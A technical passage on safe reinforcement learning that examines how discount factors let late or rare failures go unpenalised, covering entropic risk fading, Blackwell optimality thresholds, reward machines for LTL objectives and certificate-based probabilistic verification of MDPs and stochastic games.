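Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, discount the reward but not the safety constraint, which must hold with certainty at every step. They assume known, deterministic dynamics. The designer first certifies a small base set of states and a simple controller that can keep the system there forever. The agent then learns a backup policy that brings the system into the base set without passing through unsafe states. During operation, the method adjusts each action so that this safe return remains possible within a fixed time. Checking safety over that fixed time is enough to guarantee it indefinitely, because the base controller can take over once the system reaches the base set.

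Discounting does not harm the training of the backup policy. Suppose safe arrival at step k is worth γ^k, and never arriving or becoming unsafe on the way is worth 0. In a deterministic system, the best value from a state is then positive exactly when safe arrival is possible, for any γ between 0 and 1. A lower γ reduces the value of a late arrival but never to zero, and the fastest safe route has the highest value.

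In a random system, a positive value still means that safe arrival is possible, but its size depends on both the probability and the speed of arrival. At γ = 0.99, a route that arrives after 10 steps with probability 0.9 is worth about 0.81, while a route that always arrives after 50 steps is worth about 0.61. The route that fails one time in ten therefore has the higher discounted value.

In tests on lane-keeping and on aerobatic flight with a ten-dimensional quadrotor model, Yun and colleagues' method was safe in every run and outperformed all the methods they compared it with. Its guarantee depends on the model, so it doesn't cover a fault the model leaves out, such as a part that wears down over a year.

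### How risk aversion fades with delay

A risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward to avoid bad outcomes. The entropic risk measure is a standard way to express this. For a random return G and a risk aversion β > 0, it is

Entr_β(G) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. The result is the guaranteed amount the agent would accept in place of G. For small β, this amount is close to the mean of G minus β/2 times its variance, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

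Suppose an agent with β = 1 has a 10^-4 probability of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.002. The risk-adjusted loss is ln(1 − 10^-4 + 10^-4 e^20), or about 10.8, more than 5,000 times as large.

Delay changes this. Let X be the random return from step t onwards, valued at step t. In the total at the start it appears as γ^t X, and

Entr_β(γ^t X) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βγ^t X)] = γ^t Entr_β′(X), with β′ = βγ^t

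Rewards that the agent has already collected add the same constant to every option, so they do not affect its choice. At step t, the agent therefore judges future rewards with risk aversion βγ^t instead of β. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) bases its planning method on the same rescaling. For the loss of 20 at γ = 0.99, the effect is as follows.

| Delay (steps) | Risk aversion βγ^t | Risk-adjusted loss, valued when it occurs | The same loss, discounted to the start |
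|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.0034 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.0020 | 0.00000009 |

By step 1,000, risk aversion no longer adds weight to the loss, which counts at its expected value of 0.002. Discounting also shrinks that value.

Increasing β cannot fix this, because a loss L after T steps lowers the discounted return by at most γ^T L, however risk-averse the agent is. At γ = 0.99, a risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut described earlier, which risks a loss of 1,000,000, if the loss is more than about 916 steps away. An agent that considers only the worst case takes it if the loss is more than about 1,375 steps away, so even extreme risk aversion adds fewer than 500 steps.

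Moghimi and colleagues prove that this fading occurs more generally, assuming bounded rewards and a smooth utility function that always increases with the return. As t grows, the agent's ranking of actions converges to that of a risk-neutral agent, because discounted late rewards vary over such a small range that the utility function is almost a straight line there. Under conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, an agent can instead become indifferent between all its options once it has collected enough reward.

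They also show that an agent with the entropic measure loses at most βΔ²D²/8 by becoming risk-neutral at step T′, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from T′ onwards. With β = 1, Δ = 20, γ = 0.99 and T′ = 1,000, the bound is about 0.0009. This makes planning over endless runs easier, since a simple risk-neutral policy can replace the exact one after T′. But the loss is small only when measured by the discounted objective, which gives almost no weight to anything that happens after T′.

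### Other discount weights and long-run risk

Moghimi and colleagues propose treating time and risk separately. Their method works with any discount weights d_t that start at 1 and never increase, and it sets the risk aversion at step t to βd_t. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.01t), the example loss counts as about 0.0057 at step 1,000, nearly three times its expected value. For a run of known, finite length, the weights can stay at 1 throughout, and the loss then counts as 10.8 at any step.

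The best policy under such weights depends on the time and the reward collected so far, so the agent must track both. It applies the original weights throughout the run, which avoids the reversals that occur when an agent restarts hyperbolic discounting at every step. On 39 of 50 Atari games, with three random seeds per game, these agents outperformed agents that restarted the discount. The median improvement was 18%. This result supports consistent planning, but the games do not test whether an agent avoids rare, late disasters.

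The theory applies to endless runs only if the weights have a finite sum, which excludes the hyperbolic weight above. The proposed solution caps the ratio of each weight to the one before it at some value below one. The weights then eventually fall exponentially and risk aversion fades again, so general discounting postpones the fading in an endless run but doesn't prevent it.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that agents that never stop learning need risk measures for long-run behaviour. They require that the agent be able to compute its risk from a finite stretch of observations, and that new observations continue to influence its assessments and actions forever. A static risk measure, which assesses the outcome at one fixed time, cannot meet both requirements. If that time is finite, later observations have no influence, and if it is infinite, the agent needs unlimited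 memory.

They also reject nested risk measures, which build up the risk from one step to the next. They argue that because these measures are consistent over time, new observations can't change which of two options looks riskier. This argument is less convincing, because their definition of consistency requires that if one option will look less risky at the next step, it already looks less risky now. An agent can meet this requirement and still change its ranking after bad news.

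Their alternative is a class of ergodic risk measures, which they illustrate with CVaR in an average-reward MDP. Without discounting, a recurrent loss counts as much late in the run as early. Suppose a process earns 1 on every step except one in 10,000, when it loses 20. Its mean reward is about 0.998, but its CVaR, the mean over the worst 1% of steps, is 0.79, regardless of when the losses occur. A single disaster changes neither figure, because both are long-run averages.

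### Matching the repair to the length of deployment

If the designer knows an upper limit T on the length of the deployment, an undiscounted limit on the probability of failure within T steps solves the problem. It also covers shorter deployments, because the probability of having failed cannot decrease over time. Risk aversion stays equally strong over the T steps if the weight on each step stays at 1. In both cases, a discount factor γ below 1 is acceptable if 1−γ is much smaller than 1/T.

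If a deployment's length is random, an ordinary discounted constraint is correct when the deployment has a constant chance 1−γ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does. If the designer knows only the mean length M, and the length does not depend on the agent's behaviour, limiting the hazard to h at every step keeps the failure probability below hM. For a mean of 10,000 steps and a tolerated failure probability of 1%, h is one in a million. A low average hazard over the early steps is not enough, since the hazard may rise later.

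If a deployment has no known end and the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, failure is certain in the long run. A designer with an accurate model can try to keep the system in a set of safe states that it provably never leaves. Limiting the long-run failure rate is a reasonable substitute if failures can be repaired, but it doesn't protect against an irreversible failure, which happens only once and so adds nothing to the long-run rate.

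## How close to one the discount factor must be

A designer who knows the maximum length of a deployment can work out how high γ must be, but many deployments have no known end. Even then, for a single agent in a finite MDP with known probabilities and rewards, some γ below one is always high enough that raising it further doesn't change which policies are optimal. But that γ can be extremely close to one, and raising γ toward it can make the agent's choices worse.

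### The limit for failure probability

In the simplest case, the only reward is 1 for reaching a given state. If the agent arrives after N steps, with N infinite if it never arrives, the discounted value is E[γ^N]. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the largest value that any policy achieves to measure how easily an agent can still reach a state. Its method penalises an agent for breaking a vase, for example, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. The paper shows that at γ = 1 the measure equals the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the state.

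As γ approaches 1, discounted values approach the probability of reaching the state. In runs that reach the state, γ^N approaches 1, while in runs that never do, it is 0 for every γ below 1. The average over all runs therefore approaches the proportion that reach the state, which for a failure state is the failure probability.

As γ approaches 1, the discounted weight of a failure that is certain to happen can approach 1 slowly. If the failure occurs at step N, then 1 − γ^N is at most N(1−γ), so the expected weight falls short of 1 by at most 1−γ times the mean time to failure. For the pump with a hazard of one in a million per step, the expected weight reaches 0.99 only when 1−γ is about 10^-8. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), must therefore be about a hundred times the mean time to failure.

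An agent can choose well without accurate values, as long as they put its policies in the right order.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to one. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof that uses only basic algebra. For a given policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, r the vector of expected rewards and v the vector of discounted values, with one entry for each starting state. Then

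v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r

This is a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, both polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so the two values are equal either for every γ or for only finitely many.

Two policies can change order only at a γ where their values are equal. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there are finitely many such points. Above the largest, the order never changes, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as γ approaches one.

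The shortcut with an immediate gain of 1 and an expected loss of 10,000 after 1,000 steps is an easy case. Taking it once changes the return by 1 − 10,000γ^1000, which is negative when γ is above about 0.9908, so the agent then rejects the shortcut. The loss is so large that an effective horizon of about 109 steps is enough, even though the loss is 1,000 steps away.

### Switching back and forth

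With other patterns of reward, the best policy can change several times as γ rises. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent chooses once among three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives 0, then 6, then −8. Action C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9.

| γ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | A |
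| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | A |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| 0.99 | 1 | −1.90 | 0.90 | A |

Action A is best when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and B is best in between. C is never better than A, but it ties with A at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that γ may return C.

The tie affects the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example the threshold is 3/4 rather than 1/2, because action A is optimal from 1/2 onwards but another action ties with it at γ = 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier work often overlooked this difference.

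The same switching can occur with a late failure. Suppose a project costs 1 now, brings in 10 after 100 steps and causes an expected loss of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.95 its value is −0.94, because the discounted income does not cover the cost, and the agent declines. At γ = 0.99 the value is 2.6 and the agent accepts. At γ = 0.999 the late loss dominates, the value is about −360 and the agent declines again. A designer who raises γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore cause it to accept the project, including the late loss.

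Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no general limit on how many times the optimal policy can switch as γ varies. For any finite list of switching points (even in number), they construct an MDP with two policies that alternate as the unique optimum between those points. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The other leads through a chain of states with a different reward in each, so its value is a polynomial in γ. Suitable rewards make this polynomial equal 1 at exactly the listed points. For switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards along the chain can be about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The choice of policy matters little in this example, since the two values differ by less than 0.01 at every γ between 0.2 and 0.8.

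Frequent switching also requires an unusual pattern of rewards. By Descartes' rule of signs, the ranking of two policies can change as γ rises at most as many times as the difference between their expected rewards changes sign over time. If one policy has higher expected rewards up to some step and lower ones afterwards, the ranking changes at most once, and raising γ can only favour the other, more far-sighted policy. The project above has two sign changes, from cost to income and from income to disaster.

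### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor. They assume that every transition probability is a whole number divided by m, and that every reward is a whole number between −r∞ and r∞ divided by the same m. With S states, the Blackwell discount factor is then below 1−η, where

η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N)

N = 2S − 1

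L = 2 S r∞ m^(2S) 4^S

Any bound on how close to one γ must be has to depend on the precision of the numbers in the problem. If an action gains 0.999999 now and loses 1 at the next step, the agent stops taking it only once γ exceeds 0.999999, and each further nine in the gain moves that threshold closer to one.

The proof treats each switch as a root of a polynomial p of degree N, obtained by setting the difference between two policies' values to zero and clearing the fractions. Multiplying p by m^(2S) makes its coefficients whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most L. The polynomial is also zero at γ = 1, because the denominators det(I − γP) are zero there. A theorem published by Rump in 1979 gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial. Here that distance is η, so no switch can be closer to one than η.

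Dividing p by γ−1 as many times as possible shows why such a distance exists. The quotient still has whole-number coefficients, but its value at γ = 1 is now a nonzero whole number, so its absolute value there is at least 1. A polynomial with coefficients of limited size can't fall from 1 to 0 over an arbitrarily short distance.

In a two-state problem with m = 10 and r∞ = 10, the probabilities and rewards are multiples of one tenth, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then N = 3, L = 6,400,000 and η is about 4 × 10^-23. The effective horizon is about 2.5 × 10^22 steps, or nearly 800 trillion years at one step a second. The bound shows that this γ is sufficient, but not that any two-state problem needs it.

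Methods that update the value estimates in repeated passes are useless at such a γ, because the number of passes grows with the effective horizon. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, still works. A discounted MDP can be written as a linear program with γ among its coefficients, and interior-point methods solve it in time polynomial in the number of digits in the input. Writing out 1−η takes about 23 digits for the two-state example, and in general the number of digits grows no faster than S² log m + S log r∞. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies. The software must keep all the digits of 1−η, because double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 4 × 10^-23 to exactly 1.

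Later work has lowered the bound enormously. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, estimated the coefficients more tightly and separated the roots only from one instead of from each other. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compared only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal for a given γ exactly when no change of action in one state improves it. The polynomials then have degree at most S−1 and much smaller coefficients. If the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and M is the common denominator of the probabilities, any effective horizon longer than

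1 + 4 W M^(S−1) C(S+1, ⌊(S+1)/2⌋)

is sufficient, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (Both papers also cover games against an opponent.)

Multiplying all rewards in the two-state example by 10 makes them whole numbers without changing the best policy, so W = 10 and M = 10. The sufficient horizon is 1,201 steps, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.9992. The table gives the sufficient horizons for models with the same precision. Its last column gives the horizon that one difficult example actually needs.

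| States | Grand-Clément and Petrik | Gaubert and colleagues | Allamigeon and colleagues | Needed in a difficult example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 960,000 | 1,201 | 191 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^141 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 8 million | 190,000 |
| 10 | 10^553 | 8.9 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^10 |

The difficult example also comes from Allamigeon and colleagues, and it describes a late failure when gains and losses are swapped. In the start state, the agent can wait, which pays 0, or take a risky action that pays 19. (Subtracting 9 from every reward puts them all between −10 and 10 without changing the choice.) The risky action has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the first state of a chain. Each state in the chain has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the next and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The agent can never leave the last state, where it loses 1 per step.

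With ten states, each use of the risky action has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the permanent loss. An agent that keeps using it will eventually incur that loss, so waiting has the better long-run average. But waiting is better under the discounted objective only if the effective horizon exceeds about 19 billion steps. The exponential growth in the table therefore does occur in some models. The gap between the last two columns, which roughly doubles with each added state, remains open.

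The general bound can still be far larger than the horizon a particular model requires. The shortcut with a loss 1,000 steps away requires an effective horizon of about 109 steps. Tracking that delay takes about a thousand states, and for that many states even the newest bound exceeds 10^2,300 steps.

Designers who accept a nearly optimal long-run average reward can sometimes use a much lower γ. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result that setting 1−γ = ε/H is enough to get within ε of the best average, where H is roughly the number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The result applies only to "weakly communicating" models, in which the agent can always get back to any state that it could keep visiting. It therefore doesn't cover failures that are avoidable but permanent.

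### Single disasters and permanent failures

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible long-run average reward, but a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell-optimal. The difference matters for disasters that happen once, because a single finite loss does not change the long-run average.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can take a shortcut once for an extra gain of 1. In one version, the shortcut causes an expected loss of 10,000 at step 1,000, after which operation resumes. In another, it has a 1% chance of causing a permanent breakdown at step 1,000, after which the agent earns nothing. The shortcut changes the discounted return by

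- single disaster: 1 − 10,000γ^1000
- permanent breakdown: 1 − 0.01γ^1000/(1−γ)

| γ | Single disaster | Permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.57 | +1.0 |
| 0.999 | −3,676 | −2.7 |
| 0.9999 | −9,047 | −89 |
| 0.9999999 | −9,998 | −99,989 |
| Change in long-run average | 0 | −0.01 |

As γ approaches one, the damage from the permanent breakdown grows without limit, while the damage from the single disaster levels off at 9,999. A single finite loss doesn't change the long-run average, so an agent that maximises only that average has no reason to avoid the disaster. A Blackwell-optimal policy avoids it because the shortcut lowers the return at every γ above 0.9908.

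The general explanation is an expansion of a policy's value for γ near one:

v = g/(1−γ) + b + c(1−γ) + …

The first coefficient, g, is the long-run average, or gain. The second, b, is the bias, which is how much the policy earns in total above or below its average rate. Solms (2021), in *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov decision processes*, points out that several policies can have the same gain but different biases. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest gain, the highest bias among policies with that gain, and so on through the later coefficients. A single disaster lowers the bias, and a permanent failure lowers the gain.

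A Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the gain, or average reward per step, before anything else, so any lasting improvement in reward outweighs any single disaster. Suppose a change to a plant raises the reward by 0.001 per step forever but causes one expected loss of 10,000 at step 1,000. The agent rejects the change for γ between about 0.988 and 0.9999999. Above that range it accepts, as does the Blackwell-optimal policy, because the extra reward exceeds the loss after about ten million steps. Someone who cares about total reward over an endless run would agree with that choice, but someone who wants to keep the failure probability low would need to add a limit on failures, however high γ is.

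### Learning with rising discount factors

Long-run averages can register a single failure if the reward depends on what happened earlier in the run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) studies objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about whole runs, such as "never enter a failure state" or "visit the petrol station exactly once". The agent should maximise the probability that its run satisfies the rule. With ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current transition, the petrol station rule causes the same difficulty as the single disaster, because a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average as one that visits once and then stays in its usual place.

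The paper solves this with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward from it. For the petrol station, the reward is 1 per step after the first visit and 0 forever after a second. For a safety rule, the reward can be 1 per step until the first failure and 0 from then on. The long-run average then equals the probability of never failing, so a late failure counts as much as an early one. The paper proves that every LTL objective has a reward machine for which the policies with the best average also have the highest probability of satisfying the objective. The general construction doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the machine can be exponentially large because it records which transitions the agent has seen.

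The paper's algorithm learns a policy with the best average by solving a sequence of discounted problems in a simulator. In round k it sets γ = 1 − 1/k and runs a standard learning method that fails with probability at most 1/k² and otherwise returns a policy within 1/k of the best discounted value. These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. A policy whose long-run average is too low by Δ falls short by about kΔ in the discounted return of round k. This shortfall grows while the tolerance 1/k shrinks, so from some round onwards every successful round returns a policy with the best average.

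The same reasoning eventually rules out the shortcut with the single disaster, even without a reward machine, because the shortcut's shortfall tends to 9,999, far above the tolerance.

The number of rounds needed depends on the unknown model. For the shortcut that risks a permanent breakdown, γ passes the switching point of about 0.9983 after about 570 rounds. For the ten-state chain, it takes about 19 billion rounds. The algorithm does not indicate when it has run for enough rounds, and a policy may still change after staying the same for thousands of them. The paper cites a proof that, when the transition probabilities are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such objectives in finite time at a chosen level of confidence.

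## How probabilistic verification computes with discount factors near one

Probabilistic verification computes the probabilities and expected values of a modelled system, or proves bounds on them. Engineers could use it to check the undiscounted limits on failure that a discounted training objective doesn't enforce. Its standard tools usually work without a discount factor, but some specification languages include discounting, and part of the theory relies on discount factors so close to one that writing them out could take billions of digits.

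### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier receives a model, such as an MDP with known transition probabilities, and a set of target states. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) defines two quantities that users often need, neither of which involves the discount factor γ. The first is the reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a target state. For a safety question, the targets are the failure states, so this is the probability of failure. The second is the expected reward that accumulates until the run reaches a target.

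If the model leaves the choice of actions open, the verifier returns the smallest or the largest value over all policies. The largest failure probability is an upper bound for any agent that uses only the modelled actions, and the smallest is the failure probability that the safest policy could achieve. PRISM, Storm and mcsta are mature tools that compute these values.

With a reward of 1 per step, the expected total reward up to the first failure is the mean time to failure. The usual convention assigns an infinite total to any run that never reaches the target (here, a failure), so a system that fails at step 10 with probability 0.99 and otherwise runs forever has an infinite mean time to failure.

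### Temporal logics with discounting

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about whole runs. A run either obeys a rule such as "never enter a failure state" or breaks it. To measure quality as well, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, add operators whose truth values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on timing. For example, a system that answers requests promptly is better than one that answers after a long wait, although both satisfy "every request eventually gets an answer".

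Discounting also means that late failures have little effect on whether a safety rule counts as satisfied. Under exponential discounting, "never fail" has the truth value 1 − γ^i if the first failure comes at step i. At γ = 0.99, this value is about 0.1 for a failure at step 10 and 0.99996 for a failure at step 1,000. If the required value is at least 0.99, every run whose first failure comes at step 459 or later passes. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted failure cost also lets late failures pass.

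Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, use the name "event horizon" for the time beyond which nothing is significant enough to change the verdict. For a precision of ε, it lies at about

ln(1/ε) / (−ln γ)

steps, which is 458 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The algorithms depend on this horizon, because it lets them replace an endless run with a finite opening stretch. Almagor and colleagues use the same idea to translate a formula and a threshold into a finite automaton. For exponential discounting, they show that checking the threshold is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL.

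Discounting can also leave a system with no optimal schedule. In an example from Nakagawa and Hasuo, a system can do a job only once, and the formula requires that the job always still lie ahead, though violations count less the later they occur. Each postponement raises the truth value towards 1, but a system that postpones forever never does the job and scores 0. Their algorithm therefore looks for a schedule within a chosen margin of the upper limit of the achievable values.

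The logic of Almagor and colleagues keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so engineers can still write an undiscounted safety rule. But its models contain no probabilities, and a system's value is that of its worst run, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a certain one. In PCTL, a logic that Nakagawa and Hasuo mention for comparison, engineers can require an event's probability to exceed a threshold. A rule such as "the run stays safe forever with probability above 0.99" limits the undiscounted failure probability.

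### Small residuals and large errors

Discounting is also a way to approximate an undiscounted value, by setting γ close enough to one. Verification requires a γ closer to one and more precise arithmetic than choosing a policy does, because a verifier has to report the value itself.

Write x(s) for a candidate value of state s. One Bellman step replaces it with

Ψ(x)(s) = max_a [ (1−γ) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s′) ]

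where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With rewards between 0 and 1, these are normalised values, which also lie between 0 and 1. The true value v is the only x that a Bellman step leaves unchanged. The largest change that the step makes to any state is the Bellman residual, and iterative methods often stop when it is small.

A small residual doesn't imply a small error. Let ε be the residual and e the largest error of x. A Bellman step multiplies errors by at most γ, so

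e ≤ ε + γe, and therefore e ≤ ε/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99 the error can be 100 times the residual, and at γ = 1 − 10^-9 it can be a billion times the residual. The error reaches this bound if, for example, x is too high by 0.5 in every state, because one Bellman step then lowers x by only 0.5(1−γ).

Consider a machine that fails with a hazard of 10^-6 per step, and let γ be 1 − 10^-9. The only reward is 1 per step after failure, which fixes the value of the failure state at 1. The value of the working state then satisfies

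v = γ(h + (1−h)v), so v = γh / (1 − γ(1−h)) ≈ 0.999

Suppose the verifier starts from an estimate of zero. The first Bellman step changes it to about 10^-6. If the verifier stops when no value changes by more than 10^-5, it halts after this step and reports a failure value of about 10^-6 instead of 0.999. Without the early stop, it would need about 4.7 million steps to reach 0.99.

The same program halts at the same place when γ = 1, where the true value is 1, so discounting as such doesn't cause the error. A stricter tolerance helps, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 from the residual alone requires a tolerance of 10^-12. For γ = 1 − 10^-15 and an error of at most 0.01, the tolerance must be 10^-17, which is smaller than the spacing between double-precision numbers just below 1.

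### Checking bounds with one step

It is much easier to check a claimed range for the value than to compute the value. Suppose someone claims that the value of the working state lies between 0.998 and 1. One Bellman step from each bound gives

- lower bound: γ(10^-6 + (1 − 10^-6) × 0.998) ≈ 0.998000001, which is above 0.998
- upper bound: γ(10^-6 + (1 − 10^-6) × 1) = 0.999999999, which is below 1

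Because the first Bellman step raises the lower bound L and lowers the upper bound, v must lie between them. A Bellman step preserves order, meaning that if one set of estimates is nowhere above another, the same holds after the step. Since the first step raised L, no later step can lower it. The sequence L ≤ Ψ(L) ≤ Ψ(Ψ(L)) ≤ … rises to v, so L is at most v. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the upper bound is at least v.

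The pair of bounds is a certificate that a checker can confirm without repeating the millions of steps that may have gone into finding it. The checker rejects false bounds because they fail the test. For example, if someone proposes 0.9995 as a lower bound, one step gives about 0.9994999995, which is lower than the proposed bound.

Chatterjee and colleagues develop certificates of this kind for undiscounted probabilities and expected rewards. At γ = 1, the one-step test still works for upper bounds on a failure probability, but it can accept a false lower bound. For example, a safe state that the process never leaves has a failure probability of 0, but a claimed lower bound of 0.5 passes because the step returns 0.5. With any γ below one, the step would return 0.5γ, and the test would reject the bound.

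Adding a rank for each state, which bounds its distance to the target, repairs the undiscounted test. If the claim is that every policy fails with at least a certain probability, then each state with a positive claimed probability must have a finite rank, and every action in a state of finite rank must have some chance of leading to a state of lower rank. The safe state that leads only back to itself can't have a finite rank, because that rank would have to be lower than itself, so the false bound of 0.5 now fails the test.

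The repair prevents overstated bounds. Suppose some claimed probabilities exceed the true ones, and take a state where this excess is largest. The one-step test implies that every successor under the worst-case action has the same excess, and at least one of them has a lower rank. Repeatedly moving to a lower-ranked successor leads to the target with the excess unchanged. This is a contradiction, because the true probability at the target is 1 and the claimed probability cannot exceed it.

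The certificates from Chatterjee and colleagues cover every finite MDP. Some earlier proposals excluded models in which the process can circulate in a group of states forever, and others gave bounds in only one direction. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated a formally verified checker from the result. They list ordinary bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding and faults in outside software as ways a verifier can go wrong, and this approach protects against all of them.

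They also extended Storm to produce the certificates using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and they report little overhead. Rounding errors may make a certificate invalid, but the verified checker will not accept an invalid one. They used this version to produce the first formal certification of the reference results of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a shared collection of test models.

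### Concurrent stochastic games

A concurrent stochastic game models a system that faces an opponent. Two players with opposite interests choose actions at the same time, and the state and both actions determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, a defender might pick one of two servers to inspect while an attacker picks one to attack. An MDP is the special case in which one player has a single action.

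Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study how hard it is to approximate the value of a concurrent stochastic game with long-run average reward. The value is the highest average that the maximising player can guarantee, to within any margin, against every opponent. The probability of failure is a special case in which failure states are permanent and give a reward of 1 per step, while all other states give 0.

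They use discounting because near-optimal strategies for the long-run average can require unlimited memory, so a certificate can't simply list them. In a discounted game, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that the discounted values approach the long-run value as γ approaches one. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore solve a discounted game with

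γ = 1 − 2^(−2^B)

and take a sufficient B from a formula by Oliu-Barton. The table applies the formula to games with two actions per player, probabilities and rewards in multiples of 1/8, and an allowed error of 1/128.

| States | Sufficient B | Binary digits needed to write out γ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 512 |
| 5 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

For a single agent in a ten-state MDP, the newest bound on a sufficient horizon was only a 14-digit number. Players in a concurrent game may have to randomise, and near-optimal play sometimes requires playing an action with a probability as small as 2^(−2^k), where k grows with the size of the game.

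Floating-point notation can't handle these numbers exactly. It stores 1/2 and 2^(−2^n) in a few digits each, but their difference has 2^n − 1 significant binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee instead store a number as a list of signed powers of two, with the exponents written in binary. The discount factor then has two terms, 2^0 − 2^(−2^B). For B = 10, its square has three:

γ² = 2^0 − 2^(−1023) + 2^(−2048)

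The program adds two numbers by joining their lists of terms and multiplies them by multiplying every pair of terms. To compare two numbers, it subtracts one from the other and merges terms with equal exponents until all exponents differ. The largest remaining term is then greater in magnitude than all the others combined, so its sign shows which number is larger. A probability such as 1/3 is not a finite sum of powers of two, but the checker can multiply through by the denominators because it only needs the sign of each expression.

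A certificate for the game contains one strategy for each player and two pairs of bounds. The first pair bounds the value of the MDP that the opponent faces when the maximising player's strategy is fixed. The second pair bounds the value of the MDP that the maximising player faces when the opponent's strategy is fixed. The checker applies one Bellman step to each pair and confirms that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. It also confirms that every interval is at most ε/2 wide and that the two intervals for each state overlap. The maximising player can secure at least the lower end of the first interval, and the opponent can keep the result at or below the upper end of the second. These two ends are at most ε apart, so they determine the value of the game to within ε.

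### Keeping the certificates short

The hardest part of the proof is showing that suitable bounds always have a short description. Exact values can be too long to write down, and rounding each one separately can break the inequalities. In Asadi and Chatterjee's example, state A leads with no reward to state B, where the process stays and earns 1/3 per step. The normalised values are γ/3 for A and 1/3 for B. With γ = 1 − 2^(−1024), they agree in their first 1,022 binary digits, so rounding to fewer digits makes them equal. But a valid lower bound L must satisfy L(A) ≤ γ L(B), so it has to be slightly lower for A than for B.

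In this example it is enough to shrink both values by the same factor. Multiplying by 15/16 gives

- L(B) = 5/16 = 2^(−2) + 2^(−4)
- L(A) = γ × 5/16 = 2^(−2) + 2^(−4) − 2^(−1026) − 2^(−1028)

Both are short, and both pass the one-step test exactly. They are about 0.02 too low, which is the price of the short description.

A single factor won't shorten every value in a larger model, so Asadi and Chatterjee use a more flexible transformation. Let f be a function that never decreases, is convex (its slope never falls from left to right) and satisfies f(x) ≤ x. Then L = f(v) always passes the test for a lower bound. If a is the best action in state s, for an agent that maximises,

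f(v(s)) = f( (1−γ) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) )

≤ (1−γ) f(r(s,a)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(v(s′))

≤ (1−γ) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(v(s′))

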